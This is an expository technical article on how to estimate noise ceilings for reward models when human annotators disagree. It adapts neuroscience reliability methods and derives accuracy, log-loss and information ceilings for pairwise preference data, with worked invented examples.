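# Noise ceilings for measuring what reward models retain when human judges disagree

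## What a reward model is asked to retain, and why disagreement limits its score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses, ideally giving higher scores to those people would prefer. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments because people cannot read everything a language model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses.

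A reward model learns from the judgements of annotators, who compare or rate responses. Annotators often disagree, so even a perfect model cannot match every judgement. Neuroscientists have the same problem, because recordings of brain activity vary even when the same stimulus is repeated. They estimate a *noise ceiling*, which is the best score a perfect model could reach on a dataset, given the variation that no model of that kind can predict. Without such an estimate for human preferences, it is hard to tell whether a mediocre score is due to the reward model or to disagreement among annotators.

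### How judgements become a score

A preference dataset contains at least prompts, two responses to each prompt, and a label for the response that someone preferred (Shen, Sharma and Qin, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024). In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, most prompts came from real conversations between users and chatbots, and two different language models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Three to five annotators then independently judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and the finished dataset has 40,476 pairs.

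Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement before training the reward model. For each pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed best with one another. If even those three lay more than two points apart, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some annotators had missed something. They averaged and rounded the remaining judgements and excluded ties from training. The high agreement they report (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) therefore describes only the judgements that passed the filter.

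To turn such labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a positive strength, and that the probability of preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the score s is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B).

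The probability is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers add a small linear layer to a language model, which converts the final hidden state (the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the text) into a single score. For each training pair, the loss is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that this amounts to logistic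 regression on score differences.

Suppose 65% of annotators prefer A to B. If the developers train on every individual judgement, the loss for this pair is smallest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.65, which means a lead of about 0.62 for A. If they train on the majority label instead, the data contain only a win for A, so the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. The label is the same as it would be if every annotator had preferred A.

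The standard test uses held-out judgements, which were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. *From Approximation to Emergence* also calls for calibration: when the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to one response being preferred, judges should prefer that response in about 70% of such pairs.

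### Retained and lost information

The text of a prompt and its responses contains information about how people will judge them. A reward model *retains* that information to the extent that its score, or its internal representation, can still be used to predict the judgements. The textbook says that reward models "compress complex features in the data into a representation", and compression can lose information at two points. The network may not represent something that matters to people, such as a factual error. Or the final layer may merge relevant features that the hidden state does hold, so that a thorough but cold response and a warm but thin one get the same score.

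Accuracy misses some of these losses because it measures only which response the model favours, not by how much. When Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of their labels, reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found a loss of this sort in ordinary training. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. A model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 where the annotators largely agreed and 0.80 where they diverged. Training on every individual judgement should in principle have pulled only the contested pairs towards 0.5, but it lowered both averages, to 0.67 and 0.66.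 The groups are small (127 and 178 pairs), but a model that retained the disagreement should show a large gap between them.

### The problem of the 65% score

A reward model that agrees with 65% of held-out judgements may have room to improve or may already be making the best possible choices, depending on how much the annotators disagree. If they are unanimous about every pair, the responses contain all the information needed to predict the judgements, and the model has lost a good part of it. A larger network or a better loss function might then raise the score. If every pair instead splits the annotators 65 to 35, a model that always picks the majority's choice also scores 65%. It could not make better choices, so trying to improve it in these ways would be wasted effort.

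These two extremes differ in inter-annotator agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen annotators give the same judgement on the same item. Agreement is 1 in the unanimous dataset. In the split dataset it is 0.65² + 0.35², or about 0.55, because two annotators agree if both prefer A or both prefer B. Real datasets lie in between and mix easy pairs with contested ones, so getting a ceiling from an agreement figure requires some derivation.

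Some popular statistics reported as agreement measure something else. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, criticise psychologists' habit of reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how dependable a panel's average is and rises as more raters join, even if any two of them agree no better than before. Correlation ignores differences in how harshly people rate. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), Sadab and Sakhawat had three fluent Bangla speakers rate emoji summaries of sentences on a five-point scale. One annotator's average rating was 2.9 and another's was 4.4. The ratings of any two annotators correlated at about 0.17, which looks like weak agreement, but Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises such gaps, was 0.01, hardly better than chance.

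Kramer and colleagues also point out that raters disagree with themselves. If someone rates the same face differently on two occasions, other people are unlikely to match that person's ratings closely. We can't tell from an agreement figure alone whether two annotators differ because they have different preferences or because each is inconsistent.

### Three parts of one judgement

To keep these cases apart, one can write a judgement on a numerical scale as a sum:

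judgement = overall average + shared component + annotator-specific component + occasion noise.

The shared component depends on the item and is the same for everyone in the annotator population. The annotator-specific component is the part that one annotator would repeat on the same item but others do not share. Occasion noise is whatever changes when the same annotator judges the same item again. If the three components are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the judgement.

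For example, most people might think a long, careful response to a simple question is somewhat better than average, say by 0.5. One annotator dislikes long answers, which lowers their score by 0.6, but is in a generous mood, which raises it by 0.3, so they rate the response 0.2 above average. When they judge it again a week later, the 0.5 and the −0.6 still apply, but the 0.3 from their mood does not. A different annotator's judgement shares only the 0.5 with either of these.

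A reward model given only the text can predict only the shared component. An annotator-aware model, which is also given information about who is judging, could predict some of the annotator-specific component as well, but neither model can predict occasion noise.

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applies this split to real ratings. Ninety-five women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and did so again a week later. The second session is essential because a private taste for a particular painting can be distinguished from a passing whim only if it shows up again. Half of the women rated by their own taste, and the table gives the results for that group, with every term that involves the session counted as occasion noise. The table also includes an invented example, a judgement on a numerical scale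 with a total variance of 1, which later sections use in their calculations.

| Part of the variance | Invented example | Abstract artworks (Leder and colleagues) | Faces (Leder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component | 0.30 | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Annotator-specific component | 0.30 | 59.7% | 35.6% |
| Occasion noise | 0.40 | 24.4% | 19.7% |

In the invented example, two annotators' judgements of the same items correlate at 0.30, because they have only the shared component in common. Two rounds of judgements by one annotator correlate at 0.60, because both rounds also contain the annotator-specific component. The numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and do not estimate any dataset, though the shared component falls between Leder and colleagues' values for artworks and faces.

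The annotator-specific component can take two forms. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) takes its names for them from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. *Level noise* occurs when some judges are consistently more severe than others, and *pattern noise* occurs when judges value different things. Level noise cancels out in a comparison of two responses, because a judge's severity moves both scores by the same amount. The invented example also leaves out level noise, so its 0.30 is all pattern noise.

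Data that allow the full split are rare for language-model responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets with several annotators per item keep each annotator's label. In PRISM, no two annotators rated the same item, so the data can't be used to estimate what they shared. In MultiPref, four people judged each item once, so their taste can't be separated from occasion noise.

### Taste, noise, and what to do about them

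That gap allows different readings of the same disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and traced most of the disagreements to causes such as verbosity, formatting and ambiguous prompts. They conclude that over 75% reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many of the judgements express a preference at all. For example, they cite a PRISM annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They were searching for inconsistencies, so the case is little evidence of how common such swings are. But Zhang and colleagues had no repeated judgements, and even if two people have a plausible reason to disagree about length, either might choose differently a week later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026),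 ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days favoured the same response only 68% of the time.

Differences between annotators that persist when they repeat their ratings are predictable, but they may not be worth predicting. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) separates valid subjective differences from label noise, in which the reported label departs from what the person thinks, and lists ambiguous instructions as one cause of noise. Someone who misreads an instruction may misread it the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That annotator's ratings will be stable but will measure the wrong thing.

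This leaves open how to distinguish information that a reward model has lost from variation that the annotators never shared, and whether developers should model the disagreement or average it out.

Averaging is easiest to justify when most of the disagreement is occasion noise, because the errors in different judgements tend to cancel. Averaging over many annotators also removes their individual tastes, and how much harm that does depends on how those tastes differ. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) points out that a variance split measures only the size of these differences. Using public datasets with about 20,000 raters in all, Higashi tested whether people weigh the same qualities differently or want opposite things. For faces, different weights were enough to account for the ratings, so the average still gets the direction of preference right for nearly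 everyone. For artworks, 28% of raters had the opposite preference from the population on the dimension from abstract to figurative, so the average gets their preference backwards. That share was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks.

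## How neuroscience computes the best score a perfect model could reach

Neuroscientists usually average a neuron's responses to several repeats of the same sound or picture, and test their models against that average. Some noise remains in the average, so even a perfect model would not match it exactly. The noise ceiling is the correlation between the perfect model's predictions and the average, where correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The same calculation works for ratings of a language model's outputs, with each output in place of a sound or picture and different annotators' ratings in place of the repeats.

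### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose that every repeat is the sum of a signal, which depends only on the stimulus, and noise, which is independent from one repeat to the next. Let S be the variance of the signal across stimuli and N the variance of the noise. A single repeat has variance S + N. Averaging n repeats leaves the signal as it was, because it is the same in all of them, but the noise partly cancels and its variance falls to N/n. The average therefore has variance

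S + N/n.

The noise has nothing to do with the stimulus, so a prediction made from the stimulus can covary only with the signal. The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* turns this into a short proof. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the covariance between a prediction and the signal is at most the product of their standard deviations. It reaches that limit only when the prediction is the signal itself, possibly stretched or shifted. A correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two things compared, here the prediction and the measured average. When the covariance is at its limit, the prediction's standard deviation cancels out and leaves

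ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) ).

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the average, the share of its variance that would reappear in an independent, equivalent measurement.

In the invented example from the previous section, the shared component (variance 0.30) is the signal, and the annotator-specific component (0.30) and occasion noise (0.40) are the noise. Annotator-specific taste counts as noise because a model given only the text cannot predict it. If five annotators drawn at random judge each response, the variance of their average is 0.30 + 0.70/5 = 0.44. The reliability is 0.30/0.44 = 0.68, and the ceiling is √0.68 = 0.83. A reward model that predicted the shared component perfectly would have a correlation of 0.83 with the panel's average.

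| Annotators per response | Variance of the average | Reliability | Ceiling for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The ceiling rises as the panel grows, even if nobody's preferences change. The same reward model would therefore get a higher raw correlation on a dataset with ten annotators per response than on one with three.

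### How much of the signal a model has captured

Suppose a reward model correlates at 0.60 with the average of the five-person panel. Squaring the correlation shows that the model explains 36% of the variance in that average. But about a third of the variance is noise (0.14 of 0.44), so even a perfect model could explain only 68%. The reward model has captured 0.36/0.68, or 53%, of the variance that annotators share.

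*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) uses the same formula, the squared correlation divided by the reliability, to study which maths or coding-style problems a language model will solve more often after further training. Its repeats are independent training runs. Another option is to divide the correlation by its ceiling, which gives 0.60/0.83 = 0.73 for the reward model. This is the square root of 0.53, so both figures describe the same performance, 0.73 as a correlation and 0.53 as a share of variance.

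Neuroscientists developed these two ways of correcting for noise separately. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, trace both and show how they are related. In 2003, Sahani and Linden split the variance of neural recordings into *signal power* and *noise power*, which are S and N above. Their measure, *signal power explained*, is

(variance of the measured average − variance of the model's errors) / S.

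A perfect model scores 1 because its errors contain only the leftover noise. A year later, Hsu, Borst and Theunissen proposed the *normalised correlation coefficient*, which is the model's correlation with the measured average divided by the ceiling. The 0.73 in the example is this coefficient.

Schoppe and colleagues prefer the normalised correlation coefficient because signal power explained has no lower bound. They show that the numerator of signal power explained equals twice the covariance between prediction and data, minus the variance of the prediction. Predictions that vary too widely therefore lower the score, even if they rise and fall with the data. For the reward model in the example, signal power explained is 0.53 if its scores have the best possible spread. Doubling all the scores lowers it to 0, and tripling them lowers it to −1.58. Neither change affects the model's correlation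 with the panel, which stays at 0.60, or its ranking of the responses. Reward-model scores are not in the units of the annotators' rating scale, so this sensitivity would be a nuisance unless one rescaled the scores first.

Schoppe and colleagues showed the problem in neural data by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into a good prediction of a neuron's firing rate. With 60% noise, the prediction still followed some of the main peaks, but its signal power explained was −39%. A model that always predicts the same firing rate scores higher, at 0, although it captures none of the changes in the rate.

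They then predicted how 239 neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets responded to natural sounds. For neurons that the models predicted well, signal power explained nearly equalled the square of the normalised correlation. For some of the others, signal power explained was well below zero, even where the squared normalised correlation indicated that the model captured 20–30% of the explainable variance. In one group of 77 neurons, a few very negative values lowered the mean signal power explained to 15%. Counting negative values as zero would have raised it to over 19%.

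Schoppe and colleagues acknowledge that signal power explained has an advantage over normalised correlation. A high value guarantees that the predictions have roughly the right scale as well as the right pattern, whereas predictions with a normalised correlation of 1 can still have the wrong scale. They consider errors of scale trivial because multiplying by a constant removes them. This is reasonable for measuring what a reward model has retained. But when developers turn score differences into probabilities, a reward model that exaggerates the differences is overconfident. A correlation can't detect this, so developers need a separate calibration check.

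### Estimating the signal from repeats

Nobody can observe the signal directly, so its variance has to come from the repeats. Sahani and Linden's formula for it is

S = (n × variance of the average − average variance of a single repeat) / (n − 1).

For the panel of five this gives (5 × 0.44 − 1)/4 = 0.30, as it should. The formula works because S is the average covariance between two different repeats, and independent noise adds nothing to that covariance on average. If two annotators tend to rate the same responses highly, the cause must be something they share.

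Schoppe and colleagues showed that one can put this value straight into the normalised correlation coefficient:

normalised correlation = covariance of prediction and average / (standard deviation of prediction × √S).

This is the ordinary correlation, except that the standard deviation of the signal replaces that of the noisy average. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes a closely related method that estimates N from the spread among repeats of the same stimulus and subtracts N/n from the variance of the average. In the example, this gives 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30.

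Hsu and colleagues had used a more roundabout method, *split-half reliability*, which is still common. One divides the repeats at random into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two averages across stimuli. The result is the reliability of an average over half as many repeats, so it is too low for the full set. The correction comes from psychological testing, where Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out in 1910 how much more dependable a test becomes as it gets longer. If R is the reliability of the original measurement, the reliability of one that is k times as long is

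kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

The *Spearman-Brown correction* follows from the derivation above. Making the measurement k times as long divides the remaining noise by k, and rearranging the fraction gives the formula. For two equal halves, k is 2 and the formula becomes 2R/(1 + R).

To split a panel of five evenly, one can leave out a random member and divide the other four into two pairs. In the example, the pairs' averages correlate at 0.30/0.65 = 0.46. Five annotators are 2.5 times as many as two, so k = 2.5, and the formula again gives 0.68. It also gives 0.68 with k = 5 when starting from 0.30, the correlation between two single annotators.

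Different splits of real data give slightly different results, so researchers average over many of them. Twenty repeats can be split into two equal halves in 92,378 ways. The direct calculation gives one result without any splitting, which is the other reason Schoppe and colleagues recommend it.

Both methods become unstable when the data are very noisy. The estimate of S may then be close to zero, which makes the normalised correlation absurdly large, or below zero, in which case the normalised correlation is not a real number. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* adds that the split-half estimate is biased in small samples and notes, for reference, that the author's laboratory typically had hundreds of images with about 50 repeats each. Preference datasets such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* tend to have far more items but far fewer judgements of each. Having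 few judgements per item lowers the ceiling, but many items still allow a fairly precise estimate of it, because every item contributes to the average covariance.

### The missing square root

As *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* explains, the corrected split-half reliability is the largest share of variance a model could explain, and the highest correlation it could reach is the square root of that figure. Because split-half reliability is itself a correlation, it can be mistaken for the highest correlation, and this appeared to be the most common reading in a systematic analysis of the literature.

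The reason is that each noisy set of scores lowers a correlation. Comparing two panels involves two noisy averages, while comparing a perfect model with a panel involves only one. In the example, two independent panels of five would correlate with each other at 0.68, but a perfect model would correlate with either of them at 0.83. Using 0.68 as the ceiling would make the reward model's 0.60 look like 88% of the highest possible correlation, when it is actually 73%.

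This also explains how a model can agree with a group of people better than a second group of the same size does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared language models' predictions of how far ideological groups would differ on 21 survey questions with the answers of real respondents, who were repeatedly split into random halves. One fine-tuned model correlated with a half-sample at 0.47, while the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.35. The model was still below the ceiling, because a noise-free prediction could have correlated with a half-sample at about √0.35 = 0.59. All of these figures are rough because there were so few questions.

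Recent papers that compare models with average human ratings differ in whether they take the square root of the reliability. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) does not. It asked models that process both images and text to predict the emotions that people feel when looking at a picture, and compared the predictions with average ratings from several dozen people per image. For each emotion scale, it divided the model's correlation with the ratings by the split-half reliability. Leaving out the root has the largest effect on the results for arousal, meaning how stirring an image is. On one set of AI-generated images, the reliability for arousal was 0.69, and the model with the best average across all scales correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.39, which the paper reports as 56% of human agreement.

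If 0.69 is the reliability of the full panel's average, the ceiling is 0.83 and the model reached 47% of it. But Nowicki and colleagues also describe 0.69 as the correlation between two halves of the rater pool. If they did not apply the Spearman-Brown correction, the ceiling is 0.90 and the model reached 43% of it. Either way, their conclusion that models are weak on arousal holds, and the weakness is larger than they report.

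Leaving out the square root matters little when people agree. At a reliability of 0.98, which Nowicki and colleagues give for disgust, it inflates the model's relative score by 1%. At 0.69 it inflates the score by 20%, and at 0.30, the reliability of a single annotator in the running example, by 83%. The mistake therefore inflates scores most on the items people disagree about, and makes the gap in performance between easy and contested items look smaller than it is.

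In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people to rate how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person with phrases such as "a chiseled jawline", and collected about 17 ratings for each combination of phrase and gender. They calculated an intraclass correlation, which measures how reliable an average rating is when different people rate different items, and used its square root as the highest attainable correlation.

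*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates human reliability by splitting 25 people who rated the authenticity of images into groups of 12 and 13. It also takes the square root, but first multiplies the human reliability by the model's own, which lowers the ceiling. The model's reliability is the correlation between the predictions of separately trained copies. If copies of a reward model correlated at 0.90, the ceiling for the panel of five would drop from 0.83 to √(0.68 × 0.90) = 0.78. The adjusted ceiling is useful for predicting what score an architecture will get. It is less suitable for measuring what a reward model has lost, because inconsistency between training runs is one way a model loses information, and the lower ceiling would leave that loss uncounted.

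### Ceilings for agreement with single people

Some researchers correlate their model with each person separately and then average the correlations, rather than testing it against an average. This method requires a different ceiling.

Representational similarity analysis is the best-known method of this kind. Researchers record the pattern of brain activity that each stimulus evokes in a person and calculate how much every pair of patterns differs. This produces a table of differences for each person, which they compare with the table that a model predicts. The true table is unknown, so Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, let the average over all the people in the study stand in for it. They estimate the ceiling in two ways:

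- For the upper bound, they correlate each person with the group average, including that person. The result is too high because the person's own noise is on both sides of the comparison. No model can exceed it on the same data, because the average (calculated after a suitable standardisation) is the table with the highest possible mean correlation with the individuals.
- For the lower bound, they correlate each person with the average of everyone else. This removes the overlap, but the result is too low because an average over a limited number of people is still a noisy stand-in for the truth.

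If the five annotators in the running example all judged the same responses, a perfect model would correlate with a single annotator at √0.30 = 0.55 on average. The lower and upper bounds would be about 0.44 and 0.66. With fifty annotators, they would narrow to 0.54 and 0.56.

These bounds do not apply to correlations with a panel's average. The reward model that correlates at 0.60 with the average of five annotators correlates at only 0.40 with a single annotator, because a single judgement contains more noise. Dividing 0.40 by 0.55 gives 0.73, about the same as dividing 0.60 by 0.83. Comparing 0.60 with 0.55 would wrongly suggest that the model had passed the ceiling.

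Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and for better data if it reaches a ceiling that is far below 1. But with few people, reaching the lower bound is weak evidence that a model is complete. A reward model that correlated at 0.45 with single annotators would exceed the lower bound for the panel of five while capturing only 68% of the shared variance. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) introduced a newer toolbox in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. It marks a model as deficient only if it is significantly below the lower bound, which helps avoid rejecting good models but lets some deficient ones pass.

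The lower bound also appears under other names. Wan and colleagues correlate each rater with the average of the remaining raters, and describe the result both as the performance of a typical person and as one of two correlation ceilings. Only the first description is accurate, because a model can exceed this figure without being close to perfect. Several of their models matched or exceeded it for descriptions of women and non-binary people. In the running example, a typical annotator correlates with the average of the other four at 0.44. The reward model exceeds this at 0.60 but still misses nearly half of the shared variance.

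### What the annotators have to be like

The ceiling is derived mathematically, so it holds for any data that meet its assumptions. Whether a group of annotators meets them has to be tested empirically. In *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) similarly say that properties of statistical estimators, such as a lack of bias, have meaning only if the data come from a model of the assumed form, and they expect that real neural data never exactly will.

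The formula depends most on the assumption that noise is independent between annotators. If an unclear instruction misleads all of them in the same way, their errors covary and the formula counts them as signal. A reward model that has learned the shared misunderstanding then gets credit for it.

Cleaning the data can also break independence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept only the three closest answers for each item. Even if five people answered at random, the three closest answers would resemble one another, and a formula based on their covariance would indicate a signal where there was none. Computing a noise ceiling therefore requires the judgements collected before such filtering.

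The Spearman-Brown correction also assumes that the repeats are interchangeable, with the same expected value for a given item and equally variable noise. Drawing panels at random helps, because every seat has the same expected judgement before the draw, however much individual tastes differ. The correction is not exact when some items have more judgements than others, but people often use it anyway if the numbers are similar. Annotators who fall into camps with different preferences cause further problems for the estimates.

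Even when all of this holds, some of the variance counted as noise can be predictable. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, the effect shared by all training runs made up 28–36% of the variance in a single run's gains, and sampling noise only 5–7%. Most of the variance was therefore specific to individual runs but was not measurement error. Similarly, annotators' tastes in the running example account for 0.30 of the 0.70 in variance that the formula treats as noise. The ceiling of 0.83 applies to a reward model given only the text. A model also given the tastes of everyone on each panel could predict how those tastes affect the average. That effect has a variance of 0.30/5 = 0.06, so the model's ceiling would be √(0.36/0.44) = 0.90.

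All of these ceilings are for correlations with numerical ratings. Accuracy on choices between two responses has a different ceiling.

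## Ceilings for pairwise choices, in accuracy and in bits

Most preference datasets record choices between two responses instead of ratings. The ceiling for these choices depends on p, the share of the annotator population that prefers response A on a given item. A perfect reward model given only the text can predict p for every item, but it can't identify which annotator is choosing. Its best possible score depends on whether it is measured in accuracy or in bits.

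### Accuracy, log loss and information

For accuracy, the best strategy is to pick the response that more people prefer. Writing E for the average over items,

accuracy ceiling = E[max(p, 1 − p)].

The remainder, E[min(p, 1 − p)], is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach.

Log loss, which developers minimise in training, also depends on the model's confidence. If the model gives A a probability of q, its expected loss on a random vote is

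−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

This expected log loss is smallest when q = p, where it equals the *entropy* of the vote, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits. It is 1 bit for an even split, 0.81 for a 75/25 split and 0 for a unanimous choice. The lowest possible average log loss is therefore E[H(p)]. Training software normally uses natural logarithms, and dividing its losses by 0.693 converts them to bits.

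The third measure is how much the items reveal about the votes. Someone who knows only how often A wins across the dataset faces an uncertainty of H(Y), where Y is the vote. Someone who knows p for each item faces an average uncertainty of E[H(p)]. The difference is

available information = H(Y) − E[H(p)],

which is also the denominator of the retention ratio. It is arbitrary which response gets the label A, so developers can balance the labels by shuffling them. H(Y) is then 1 bit, and the available information is 1 − E[H(p)].

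The invented example from the earlier sections shows how these ceilings relate to correlations. Suppose annotators choose whichever response they would rate higher, the two responses' ratings are independent, and every component is normally distributed. Two normally distributed quantities with correlation r have the same sign with probability 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π. Two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.30, so their choices agree 60% of the time. A perfect model correlates with one annotator at 0.55, so it predicts 68% of choices. The available information is only about 0.15 bits per choice. An annotator-aware model that knew everyone's tastes could predict 78% of choices.

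### Why agreement does not fix the accuracy ceiling

In this example the accuracy ceiling is 8 points above inter-annotator agreement, but the gap differs between datasets. To see why, let d = |2p − 1| be the lead of the more popular response, which is 0 for an even split, 0.5 for a 75/25 split and 1 for a unanimous choice. On a single item,

best accuracy = (1 + d)/2

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + d²)/2.

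The accuracy ceiling depends on the average lead, while the agreement rate, a, depends on the average squared lead, which is 2a − 1. Because d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so the average lead is at least 2a − 1. And because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, the average lead is at most √(2a − 1). Therefore

a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ 0.5 + 0.5√(2a − 1).

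When agreement is 0.75, the ceiling can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85. It is 0.75 if half the items are unanimous and half are even splits, and 0.85 if every item splits the annotators about 85 to 15. The range is widest when agreement is 0.625, where it runs from 0.625 to 0.75.

The step from agreement to a ceiling is derived here from an inequality in Cover and Hart's *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967). They studied a classifier that copies the label of the most similar known item. With unlimited data, that item is practically identical to the new one, so copying its label is like using one annotator's vote to predict another's, and the error rate is 1 − a. They showed that this error rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error, and solving for R gives the upper limit above. Their proof required some conditions on the data, which Devroye (1981) removed in *On the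 Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*.

### The same accuracy with different amounts of information

Two datasets can also have the same accuracy ceiling but very different amounts of available information. The two datasets described next are invented and have balanced labels, and their figures are calculated here from the definitions. In the uniform dataset, annotators split 75 to 25 on every item. In the mixed dataset, they are unanimous on half the items and evenly split on the other half.

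| | Uniform dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ceiling | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Lowest log loss (bits) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Available information (bits) | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The mixed dataset contains more information because a perfect model can predict some of its votes with more confidence than others, whereas in the uniform dataset it predicts every vote with the same low confidence.

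These are the extremes for this accuracy ceiling. With balanced labels and an accuracy ceiling of C, the available information is between 1 − H(C) and 2C − 1. The lower limit is a form of *Fano's inequality*, which relates error rates to entropy. It holds because the average of H(p) over items can't exceed the entropy of the average split. The upper limit holds because H(p) is always at least twice the minority's share.

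A reward model can therefore reach the accuracy ceiling while losing most of the information. Suppose a model picks the right response on every unanimous item in the mixed dataset, but gives its choice a probability of 0.75 on every item, contested or not. Its accuracy is 0.75, the same as a perfect model's, but its log loss is 0.81 bits instead of 0.50, so it retains only 0.19 of the 0.50 bits. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models trained on majority labels, which were as confident about contested pairs as about the others.

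### Which vote the model has to match

So far the target has been the vote of one randomly drawn annotator. Developers often test against a panel's majority vote instead, which has a different ceiling. The majority is more predictable than a single vote because minority votes are usually outnumbered. If three annotators judge an item that splits the population 75 to 25, their majority matches the population's with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

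A third possible target is the majority choice of the whole population. A perfect model always matches that choice, so the ceiling is 1 wherever a majority exists.

| Target | Ceiling, uniform dataset | Ceiling, mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One random vote | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Majority of three | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Majority of five | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Majority of nine | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Population majority | 1.00 | 1.00 on the unanimous half, undefined on the rest |

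Larger panels raise the ceiling in the uniform dataset but not in the mixed one, because no panel size makes an even split predictable. Nobody can observe the population majority directly, so tests use a panel's majority instead. In the uniform dataset, the majority of a five-person panel differs from the population majority on about 10% of items, so a perfect model would appear to be wrong on those items.

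### Why small panels make the ceiling look too high

Calculating any of these ceilings requires p. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposed estimating the Bayes error by averaging min(p, 1 − p) over items. This requires neither a trained model nor the items themselves, and is unbiased if p is known. In practice, one has to replace p with A's share of the votes, which gives a *plug-in* estimate.

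With few votes per item, the plug-in estimate is too high on average because it treats chance majorities as real ones. Suppose three annotators judge an item on which the population is evenly split. They are unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives a ceiling of 1, and otherwise split 2 to 1, which gives 0.67. The estimate averages 0.75, but the true ceiling is 0.50. With one vote per item, the estimate is always 1.

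| Votes per item | True ceiling 0.50 | True ceiling 0.65 | True ceiling 0.75 | True ceiling 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Collecting more items doesn't reduce the upward bias, because every item has it. With two or three votes per item, the plug-in ceiling averages exactly (1 + a)/2. At an agreement of 0.75 this is 0.875, higher than any ceiling compatible with that agreement.

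Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the plug-in method never overestimates the Bayes error on average, so its accuracy ceiling is never too low on average. They also showed that, with m votes per item, the bias shrinks as 1/m for items with a clear majority but only as 1/√m for even splits.

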